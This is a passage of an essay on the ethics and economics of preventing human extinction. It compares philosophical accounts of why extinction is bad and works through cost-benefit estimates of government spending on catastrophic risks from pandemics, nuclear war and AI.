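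The main weakness of this reason is that it depends on attachments people happen to have. A nurse who relieves pain, or a man who loves swimming, can go on doing worthwhile things in an infertile world. Scheffler can reply that losing a large part of what gives life meaning is bad enough. But if a whole generation stopped caring what came after it, this reason would disappear. In *A good exit*, Handfield takes a similar view of the last few generations of humans, whenever they live. Their main reasons to prolong the species will come from their own attachments and projects. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects these to eventually favour a quicker extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

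Contractualists also start with existing people, but they ask what those people could object to. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible objections to extinction:

1. Millions of possible people would never live.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would be hurt or killed.
4. They would also suffer psychologically.

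She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. As Curran pointed out, people who never exist have no complaint of their own, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person. So a war that killed everyone would be terribly wrong for the same reasons as other wars that kill people, and the extinction of the species would not be a further reason.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that she assumes merely possible people have no claim to exist. They argue that nothing in contractualism itself requires this, so a contractualist could hold that extinction wrongs the people it prevents from existing. But if possible people have claims, a couple who could easily have another child owe something to a person who will never exist. Their own plans may well outweigh that obligation, though many people would deny that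 they owe the child anything at all.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, proposes that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful or good for someone. He cites our capacity for language and reason, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require making more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we want to survive without wanting more Sphinxes.

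Frick can therefore distinguish between futures that a total utilitarian has to rank equally. Suppose that in one future 10 trillion happy people all live at once, and then humanity dies out. In another, the same number of equally happy people live over 100,000 years, with 100 million born each year. Frick has a reason to prefer the longer future even though it contains no more happiness.

Finneron-Burns replies that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If Frick values individual humans, he can respect them fully without creating any more, and humanity will end. If he values humanity as something beyond its individual members, he has to explain how to prolong it without creating more of them. But her own comparison with a forest suggests an answer. Someone who wants a forest to last has to replace trees as they die, but doesn't have to plant a second forest or make the first one denser. Frick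 can likewise want enough new people to keep humanity going. He still has to say how many are enough, and Finneron-Burns is right that there is no obvious answer.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) raises a harder problem about how much this value weighs. His targets include Scheffler, who has also argued that humanity has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to it. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and each life is either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1). Survival is better than extinction if every life is good, but if every life is bad, Frick would presumably prefer extinction, since he doesn't want a humanity that "grimly soldiers on".

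Now imagine turning the good lives into bad ones, one at a time. If humanity's own value is *V*, survival is better than extinction as long as

(number of good lives) − (number of bad lives) + *V* > 0.

If *V* is less than 2, it affects the verdict only when the good and bad lives balance exactly, so humanity's final value is less than the difference in value between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If *V* is a billion, survival stays better until the bad lives outnumber the good by a billion. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose a billion rather than a million. He also doesn't think it helps to call survival and extinction "imprecisely equal" in the middle of the range, because extinction must become clearly better at some point, and any choice of that point looks just as arbitrary.

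This objection probably doesn't show that humanity has no value of its own. Most people think that both great buildings and builders' lives matter, though hardly anyone could say exactly how many injuries a cathedral is worth. The objection also applies only to futures in which at least half of all lives are bad, so Frick's reason still holds in more hopeful ones. But it does expose a gap in his account. He doesn't say how large *V* is, so we can't tell how much we should give up to protect it.

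### The dead and their unfinished work

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that ending humanity would wrong some past people even if every living person agreed to it. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that someone who makes a sacrifice for us entrusts us with a duty to get as much value from it as we can. Ending humanity would make our forebears' sacrifices less worthwhile, and so wrong them, even though nothing we do can make their lives go worse.

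In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns makes two objections to Kaczmarek and Beard's argument. The first is that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a resistance fighter died in 1944 so that the children of her town would grow up free. They did grow up free, and it is hard to see why she would also need an endless line of their descendants. The second is that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without enough support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. This is particularly damaging if the argument is meant to appeal to people with a person-affecting view, who may reject that assumption. The argument works best for sacrifices whose benefits are still to come, such as hardship endured to begin a project that would take centuries.

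Knutzen doubts that we have duties to make past sacrifices worthwhile, but thinks the projects themselves give us a reason to continue them. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because humanity had not yet completed some of its long endeavours. Knutzen's main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and can make progress towards it. He describes art as different because we can hope that people will go on painting, but not that they will finish. On his account, extinction is bad partly because it stops us from completing, or making progress on, projects with worthwhile goals.

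Knutzen argues that this value is distinct from welfare. Suppose that in one future 10 trillion people live without making any further discoveries, while in another 1 trillion people work out a unified theory of physics and learn how common intelligent life is. If people are equally happy on average in both, the larger population has more total welfare, but he thinks we could reasonably choose the smaller one because its history is more meaningful.

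Someone who thinks only welfare matters will find this strange. Knutzen himself compares it to a human chain of lights that would look beautiful from space if anyone were there to see it. Making such a pattern would be pointless if nobody ever enjoyed it, and the objection is that the same holds for a pattern of discoveries over centuries. He answers that people can take part in science, identify with it and find meaning in it, and that understanding nature is worthwhile in itself. That answer will satisfy only readers who already think some things are worth achieving apart from the welfare they bring. Knutzen more or less admits this, but points out that the objection also starts from a contested view.

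His account also gives us no reason to prevent extinction if humanity never began such projects or has completed them all. And it may not give us a reason to preserve *humans*, because intelligent machines might be able to carry on with physics and finish the work after we had gone. Finneron-Burns notices the same problem in other accounts based on human achievements. She responds by including human bodies in the definition of humanity, and suggests that we may care who makes the discoveries because we feel kinship with our own species.

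### A Christian account

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener argues that Christian morality largely supports the effective altruist view that reducing existential risk is extremely important, though for different reasons. Riedener doesn't think there is a single Christian doctrine on the matter, and starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Many Christians still accept Aquinas's central ideas, even where his own interpretations of them have lost their appeal.

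In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas held that natural law directs people to preserve life, to have and raise children, to live in society and to seek the truth about God. He argued that the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole, so some people may vow never to have children as long as enough others do have them. By this reasoning, a generation in which nobody had children would break natural law, regardless of how many people would otherwise have lived after it.

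Christians can disagree about how far the duty extends. In the comments on Gavin Leech's essay *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), one reader points out that the command in Genesis is to fill the earth, which humanity has arguably done. The reader adds that God may act alongside human beings, which gives Christians somewhat less cause for worry than atheists. Another participant replies that God might work through ordinary causes, including human effort, so believers couldn't leave the problem to him. The account gives no reason to people who don't share its theology, unless they can restate it in secular terms as stewardship of something they did not make.

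### Three ways for humanity to end

These accounts differ about the end of the species when we consider it separately from the suffering and early deaths that would usually come with it. They seem to agree as long as we think of extinction as a violent disaster.

In one imagined case, everyone freely decides not to have children. The last people live long, comfortable lives, looked after by machines, and nobody regrets the decision. In a second case, someone releases an undetectable gas that kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. A third case compares a war that kills 99% of the world's eight billion people with a war that kills them all. Derek Parfit made this last comparison famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but that the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

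| Account | Everyone chooses to have no children | Everyone dies suddenly and painlessly | Is killing 100% much worse than killing 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, for comparison | A vast loss | A vast loss | Yes, if the survivors would recover |
| Scheffler (attachments) | Bad if people still care about what outlasts them | Bad, though nobody lives to feel the loss | Yes, if the survivors would carry on what people valued |
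| Finneron-Burns (contractualism) | Not wrong | Wrong, because it kills people | No |
| Frick | Bad | Wrong, and worse than the deaths alone | Yes, if the survivors would flourish |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | Wrong | Wrong, and wrongs the dead as well | Yes |
| Knutzen | Regrettable while work remains | Regrettable, apart from the deaths | Yes, if the survivors would resume the work |
| Aquinas (natural law) | Wrong | Wrong | Probably |

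Kaczmarek and Beard explicitly state their verdict on unanimous extinction. Most of the other verdicts are only what each account seems to imply, and its author might qualify them.

Readers are most likely to reject the contractualist verdict on universal childlessness. But it is less odd than it looks, because the alternative is to tell some people that they ought to have children they don't want. Frick and Knutzen can avoid this by saying that the end of humanity would be bad without claiming that anyone has a duty to become a parent to prevent it. Kaczmarek and Beard have more trouble avoiding it, since they think a universal decision not to have children would wrong someone.

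The gas leaves people no time for grief or fear, so Scheffler's point that we would *feel* our projects had become pointless gives him no objection to it beyond the deaths. But he also thinks we want the things we value to survive us, and the gas frustrates that wish even if nobody finds out.

In Parfit's comparison, the smaller war leaves 80 million people alive. To a contractualist, the larger war is worse because it kills them too, but they make up only 1% of its dead. The smaller war would even cause more grief, because it would leave survivors to mourn. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses "equivalence views" for positions on which the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it comes about, and "further-loss views" for those on which we lose something more. Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard, and Knutzen all hold further-loss views. Parfit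 observed that people needn't be utilitarians to hold such views, because some care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in all three may still lie ahead.

On most of these accounts, how bad a catastrophe is depends on what the survivors do next. Finneron-Burns imagines one that leaves a single man and woman able to feed themselves but not to rebuild the population, and doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be comforted by their survival. Frick and Knutzen value certain abilities, and would say much the same of a larger group that had permanently lost them.

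### One danger to many goals

Perhaps we don't need to choose among these accounts, since extinction would frustrate almost any goal. Leech argues this with the example of someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. She could visit galleries, campaign for public funding or earn money to support painters, but she also has reason to reduce existential risk, because there will be no more art if everyone dies. The same argument works for friendship, knowledge, justice or democracy. Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred such goals from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld.

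Leech argues that preventing extinction should be the *most important* aim for people with any of these goals, which is a stronger claim than the obvious one that the end of the world would be bad from many points of view. The stronger claim holds only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and we can do something about it. Leech thinks it implausible that one lifetime spent promoting art directly could outweigh all the art of the future, provided we are consequentialists and give future lives reasonable weight. He puts his confidence in the argument at 70%.

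Leech says the argument shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on which goal a consequentialist has, but not that it is independent of one's moral framework. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who wants to promote honesty might tell a lie if it would make a thousand other people more truthful, while someone who honours honesty wouldn't lie. Kantians and Aristotelians often think of values in the second way, and on that view a woman who keeps her own promises need not feel obliged to ensure that people still keep theirs in the year 3000. Leech mentions the philosopher Theron Pummer's claim that every minimally plausible ethics must include some promotion. Even if Pummer is right, a duty to do some promotion can leave preventing extinction a low priority.

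Leech's longtermist argument also depends on the size of the future, though not on welfare. The art lover can regret extinction without knowing how much art there will be. But to make preventing extinction her first priority, she has to compare the art she could support now with all the art that might ever exist. The comparison favours the future because it could contain so much more art, so the argument will not persuade someone who cares chiefly about the artists in her own city.

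One of Leech's readers points out that the same reasoning gives anyone whose main goal is to abolish cruelty, injustice or pain an equally simple argument *for* extinction, which would end all three. Leech thinks few people treat such a goal as their primary value. The reader replies that more people want to prevent these evils than share any particular positive goal, so the answer depends on how we weigh good against bad. That seems right, so we can't settle the matter by counting the goals extinction would frustrate.

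### Views outside the agreement

Antinatalists think it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring people into existence. Absolute negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering, and a world without sentient life contains none. People with either view may see the gradual end of humanity as an improvement. Others think happiness matters too, but less than suffering, and they often work on preventing futures with astronomical amounts of suffering rather than extinction. Leech admires this work but accepts that his argument does not cover the people who do it.

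According to *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, groups such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement favor extinction mainly to spare the natural world further damage, while a few people think humanity deserves it as punishment for its atrocities. A reader of Leech's essay tries to win over the environmentalists by noting that the brightening sun will kill most plants and animals in 500 million to a billion years unless someone shades the Earth or moves them to other planets. This may persuade people who want species to survive as long as possible, but not those who want humans to leave nature alone.

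Concern for individual animals creates a more serious doubt, because people can share it without disliking humanity. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen discusses the view that, because people mistreat so many animals and are likely to continue, we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable. He adds that we might treat artificial minds just as badly if we came to see them as tools. Ordinary total utilitarians would have to agree that extinction would be desirable if they became convinced that future suffering would exceed future happiness.

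Very few of these views permit killing people to bring about extinction. An antinatalist can welcome universal childlessness and still condemn killing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living. Most of these dissenters could therefore support defences against engineered pandemics for the sake of the living. They would be much less likely to support a scheme whose only purpose was to let a few thousand people survive in bunkers and repopulate the world.

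### How strong a priority each reason gives

The $100 billion programme described earlier, which cuts the probability of extinction by one in a thousand, would save 8 million living people in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 25 million. For the programme to do as much good, extinction would have to be as bad as 25 billion deaths (25 million divided by one in a thousand). The deaths of everyone alive account for 8 billion of these, so any further reasons to prevent extinction would have to count for as much as another 17 billion deaths.

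Scheffler's reason is not strong enough to make up the difference. Even if losing the point of one's projects were as bad as dying, it could happen to only 8 billion people. The debt to the past does not look strong enough either. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so extinction would have to wrong each of them, on average, by about a sixth of what a person loses by dying. Many of them died as infants, and most of the rest probably made no great sacrifice for distant generations.

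Frick and Knutzen could consistently say that the end of humanity is worse than 17 billion deaths, but neither gives a way to work out any figure. Knutzen says he hasn't shown how much weight unfinished projects should have, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh them. Finneron-Burns sees the same difficulty in climate policy. People could make humanity's survival more likely by consuming much less, but deep enough cuts would cause real suffering, and she isn't sure that any value of humanity as a whole could justify that.

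A contractualist doesn't add up lives, so measuring her reasons in this way would be misleading. She has very strong reasons against *causing* extinction. A laboratory that exposed the whole world to a serious risk of death for its own profit would wrong everybody alive. But, as Curran's example of the ten patients showed, she has weaker reasons to pay for protection against small risks. Aquinas's natural law similarly forbids destroying humanity, but a Christian also has duties to feed the hungry and care for the sick, and needs a further argument to decide whether preventing extinction should come before them. Riedener thinks reducing existential risk would rank very high.

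Someone who accepts several of these reasons can add them together, and the total might well reach the threshold of 17 billion. The reasons could also matter a good deal without reaching it. A government can spend money on preventing extinction without ranking it above every other problem, just as it can pay for a fire brigade without ranking fire above disease. The threshold also depends heavily on cost. If the programme cost $32 billion instead of $100 billion, it would save living people as cheaply as bednets do, and even a small further reason would be enough to favour the programme over bednets.

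## The case from the interests of people alive today

A transport department deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous junction uses cost-benefit analysis. It asks whether preventing the accidents is worth more to its own citizens than the work would cost them, not whether the money would save more lives if spent on bednets. Officials can apply the same analysis to catastrophes without any view about people who might live in a thousand years.

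They do need a way to compare safety with money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and removing the risk would save one of their lives on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This figure summarises what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Economists estimate it from surveys, from sales of products such as smoke alarms, and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay.

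### Posner's prices for catastrophe

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, applied this method to the end of civilisation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He focused on asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism, and a particle accelerator accident that could turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. According to The Harvard Crimson, he drew on work by W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, who estimated the median value of a statistical life at about $7 million for American workers in their prime.

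In a talk about the book, which the magazine Reason covered, Posner imagined a terrorist attack that released a plague and killed 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $700 trillion and the pain and suffering at another $300 trillion, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's estimate, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the annual probability of the attack by more than one in 500,000.

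The method compares costs and benefits over the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year. Teaching people the warning signs and installing sirens would probably cost less than the expected losses. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives but would cost too much in most places.

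In *The Big One*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) is persuaded that all four of Posner's risks deserve more attention, but not by Posner's general method. He complains that Posner developed the framework thinly, applied it unevenly, and relied on separate arguments for each risk. The method can settle little when nobody knows the probability, as with the accelerator. Before a new collider opened in 2000, one team of assessors put the upper limit on the annual risk at one in 500,000, but different assumptions gave limits of one in 50,000 and one in 500 billion. With today's population, the expected toll at those two extremes ranges from 160,000 deaths a year to one death every 60 years.

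### Baum's alternatives to the far future

Posner also argued that some measures against extinction were worth taking even for someone who valued only the present generation and the next. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, extends this to people who care only about their own communities, or themselves. Baum accepts the longtermist argument but asks how often anyone needs it, because the available studies suggest that many people care little about the distant future. In one study, people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives then.

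His first alternative argument is that nuclear war, pandemics and nearly all the other catastrophes he lists could happen within decades, so preventing them protects people alive now. The exceptions are remote astronomical events, such as the Sun's gradual warming, and possible replies to messages sent to very distant civilisations.

The second alternative works even for someone who doesn't care about catastrophes. Many protective measures have unrelated advantages, called "co-benefits". Better insulation can save a building's owner money, and a stronger public health system helps with ordinary outbreaks as well as extreme ones. Officials can also add protection to work they are already doing, which disaster planners call "mainstreaming". A coastal town revising its building plans can allow for storm surges at little extra cost, and Baum thinks space agencies could build a refuge into missions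 planned for other reasons.

Baum judges that these two approaches could motivate action against a large portion of the total risk, probably a large majority, but he gives no figures and leaves the quantitative work to later research. He also lists measures requiring sacrifices so great that perhaps only the far future could justify them, including abandoning a promising technology or permanently blockading islands like Japan and Britain against disease. We need quantitative estimates to determine which measures near-term interests are enough to justify.

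### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* provides those numbers for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and their calculation has six steps.

1. **Risk per century.** They take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe.
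2. **Risk per decade.** A constant risk that adds up to 17% over a century is about 1.85% a decade.
3. **Risk per person.** A catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people (the population will stay below nine billion until 2035). If everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in one this decade is 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. Shulman and Thornley put this at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
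4. **Cost and effect.** A ten-year programme would cost less than $400 billion and cut the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
5. **Lives saved.** That cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
6. **Value.** At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

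The programme costs about $1,200 per American and provides protection worth about $1,960. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme's benefits would exceed its costs even if the government ignored everyone born later.

The programme includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, and a network to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. It also includes arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Their other cautious choices include assuming that the government pays the full cost at the start but the protection arrives only after ten years, and ignoring disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

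The programme looks much less impressive to a philanthropist who can help people anywhere. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life saved worldwide, which is still twenty times what it costs to save a life with bednets. So the calculation gives the US government a reason to protect its citizens, but it doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is the best use of a donor's money.

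### Which numbers matter most

Shulman and Thornley use Ord's percentages only to make a cut of 0.1 percentage points seem modest, since it removes about 5% of a 1.85% risk. The percentages don't enter the final multiplication. To defend the size of the cut, they ask us to imagine a huge number of ways the present world could turn out to be, each represented in proportion to the evidence for it. They think the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, a judgement that no experiment could confirm.

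With everything else fixed, the programme breaks even at a value of $4.3 million a life, or at a discount rate of about 12%. Neither is close to the figures that US agencies use. It also breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points, but an estimate of that cut could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high and the programme removes the same share of the smaller risk, it cuts the risk by only 0.01 points, which is too little to break even.

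| Assumptions | Benefit to Americans | Benefit ÷ $400 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious case: 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious case, counting only Americans alive now | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Cautious case at $10 million a life | $923 billion | 2.3 |
| Cautious case, but $100,000 per year of healthy life | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| Cautious case with a tenth of the effect | $65 billion | 0.16 |
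| Favourable case: 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| Favourable case with a tenth of the effect | $805 billion | 2.0 |

The $7 million figure is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and $11.8 million is its main estimate for that year. The economist Charles Jones wrote in 2025 that US agencies usually use $10 million or more, so $7 million looks cautious. The discount rates come from a 2008 article, which reported that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use 3% and 7%, while the Environmental Protection Agency used 2% and 3%. A different official rate would change the result much less than a different estimate of the programme's effect. At 2%, for instance, the benefit in the cautious case rises to about $1.04 trillion.

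Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. But that would be more than a quarter of the total risk of 1.85 points, and the budget is poorly suited to achieving it because about $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion goes to biological risks. Engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3 points of the total on Ord's figures, so even a perfect biological programme could not achieve a 0.5-point cut alone. Shulman and Thornley note that Ord's 3% covers only existential catastrophes, so the chance that a pandemic kills 5 billion people should be higher.

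Ord's 10% figure for AI, by contrast, may overstate the risk of mass death, because it includes dystopias that might leave nearly everyone alive. If only half of the catastrophes it covers killed 5 billion people, the total for all three risks would fall from 17% a century to about 12%. The figure for nuclear war is also uncertain, because scientists disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would destroy most of the world's crops.

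### Ord's doubts about the calculation

In comments on a draft of the chapter, Ord agreed that concern for living people could justify substantial spending, but doubted that the calculation went far enough. A government should judge each part of a programme separately, because a very good project can otherwise hide a poor one. If the whole programme only just passes, some of its parts probably fail.

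We can apply this test roughly by dividing the budget. At the cautious values, each $10 billion has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The $10 billion for AI safety and governance would pass if it removed about 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply for the decade. The $300 billion for biological defences would have to remove about 15% of the corresponding pandemic risk. The case for the AI spending therefore depends much less on how well the money works, although the AI risk is the most speculative of the three.

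The biological programme can also be justified without estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley estimate from history that a pandemic this bad occurs about once a century. Preventing one in five would lower the annual chance by 0.2 percentage points, which would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the programme's annual cost of $30 billion. They think the programme could easily achieve this. The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it was based on 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million.

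According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, removing one danger can make people less willing to pay to remove another. Asteroid deflection, for example, might be worth less once the world had dealt with climate change, even if the technical task were the same. A government that split up a programme and approved each project separately could therefore buy more protection than its citizens wanted.

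Ord's strongest objection is that the programme would be worth much less to other countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he estimates that its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same programme would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Even in the favourable case, the benefit would fall from $8.05 trillion to about $320 billion, which is less than the cost. Most countries are smaller or poorer than the United States, and would have even less reason to pay for the programme alone.

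Thornley answered that countries could share the cost, and that reasonable assumptions would be more favourable to the programme than the cautious ones. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone. Thornley's example of a successful agreement is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone, and more if others joined. The example offers hope for cases where one large country has enough reason to act first, and the calculation for this programme suggests that the United States does.

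### Jones on artificial intelligence

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Jones begins with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. They gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's average output per person.

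His model describes someone who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, and chooses the division that maximises

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x* on safety, and *βV* is the value of the rest of the person's life, discounted to the present. Future generations don't appear in the formula.

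For his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The optimal policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the size of the risk, the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The optimal share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

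The larger figures in this draft, from March 2025, are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. Even using Jones's lower figure of $56,000 for average consumption, that is about $88,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000. The likely reason is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If so, the 15.8% and 8.1% are much too high.

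A weaker conclusion still holds. Spending 1% of output on AI safety every year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person, on Jones's figure of $85,000 for average output per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Nobody knows whether so much money could achieve this. But Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and a much smaller increase than Jones proposes would need to reduce the risk by much less to be worthwhile.

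Jones's calculation is only partly independent of theirs. On Ord's figures, AI poses a risk of about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline. Both calculations also rely on expert opinion to estimate the danger and on similar official values for a life. Jones adds a second method of working out how much to spend. He suggests that even modest concern for the future would strengthen the case. Counting one future generation, equal in size to the present one, raises his baseline recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%, although the same problem with units affects both numbers.

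Living people also have reasons to want AI, because it might make them richer and cure their diseases. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI reduced mortality, people who cared only about themselves might reasonably accept a fairly large risk that it would kill everyone. The interests of the living therefore support making AI safer more clearly than they support delaying it.

### The overshoot argument

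Shulman and Thornley also prefer cost-benefit analysis for a democratic reason. They say the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation as well as reasonable ones. Suppose a government counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people equally, and the only way to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million is to halve everyone's income. Halving incomes would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive, so the government should do it if it simply adds up lives.

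RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh, which values 3 quadrillion future lives at $50,000 each, for a total of $150 quintillion. On this basis it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a catastrophic asteroid strike, over nine times the size of the world economy. That limit is correct only if the chance of such a strike is one in 200,000 each year. With the one in a billion chance used in the asteroid test, the limit would be $150 billion a year, so the absurdly high figure comes partly from the probability and not just from counting future people.

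Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on the longtermist argument would spend heavily on reducing existential risk. It could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never left. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. Cost-benefit analysis instead starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, and US agencies already have to use it for major regulations. Shulman and Thornley argue that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

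Ord denies that longtermism has to lead to extremes. As his five grounds for protecting humanity suggest, many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without relying on the number of future lives, and he sees no reason why all of them should lead to extremes. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may impose. Most of us think foreigners matter as much as our compatriots, but few conclude that the government should tax us into poverty to help them.

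Ord also points to what longtermists propose. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world spend at least a hundred times more on existential risk than it does now, and perhaps eventually 1% of its output. Shulman and Thornley's programme would take about 0.14% of US output a year. Ord's long-term target is roughly seven times as large a share, but still far less demanding than halving everyone's income.

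Thornley replies that he and Shulman were criticising only the argument from vast numbers of future lives. Other arguments may avoid extremes, he says, but a finance ministry can't use them to work out how much risk a project must remove for each billion dollars. This is a fair point about budgeting, since Frick and Knutzen, for example, put no figure on what humanity's survival is worth.

The overshoot argument is therefore a reason not to let the longtermist calculation alone set a budget. It is weaker against longtermists who accept limits on sacrifice, as Greaves and MacAskill do in their argument about duty. Cost-benefit analysis can also recommend more spending than voters would accept. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death would justify charging every citizen $100,000, which many couldn't pay. Such estimates of the value of a life come from people's willingness to pay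 for much smaller reductions in risk, and we can't assume that this willingness keeps rising in proportion to the reduction.

Cost-benefit analysis isn't neutral between moral views either. It adds up small reductions in risk across many people, which the anti-aggregationists Curran describes would reject. It values lives less in countries where people can pay less for safety, and it often excludes foreigners. Its advantage is that governments already use it and citizens broadly tolerate the results, so neither has to adopt a new moral theory to accept a proposal to prevent pandemics.

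Ord also objects to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". If it means only that such policies would fail, he agrees that longtermists should take this into account. But he denies that arguing for future generations is undemocratic. Voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and people often admire leaders who persuade the public to accept a new moral cause, as opponents of slavery did. Thornley accepts that such advocacy is legitimate. He and Shulman encourage it, because they think governments should also count what citizens would willingly pay to benefit future generations. They object to governments imposing heavy burdens that go far beyond this.

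### Whether cost-benefit analysis persuades anyone

A cost-benefit analysis can justify a policy without persuading voters to support it. Ord thinks cost-benefit reasoning influences civil servants making routine decisions but has little effect on voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. He would also use longtermist arguments, because he thinks they can be popular. Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a test for which policies governments should fund, and that campaigners could use other arguments to get those policies adopted.

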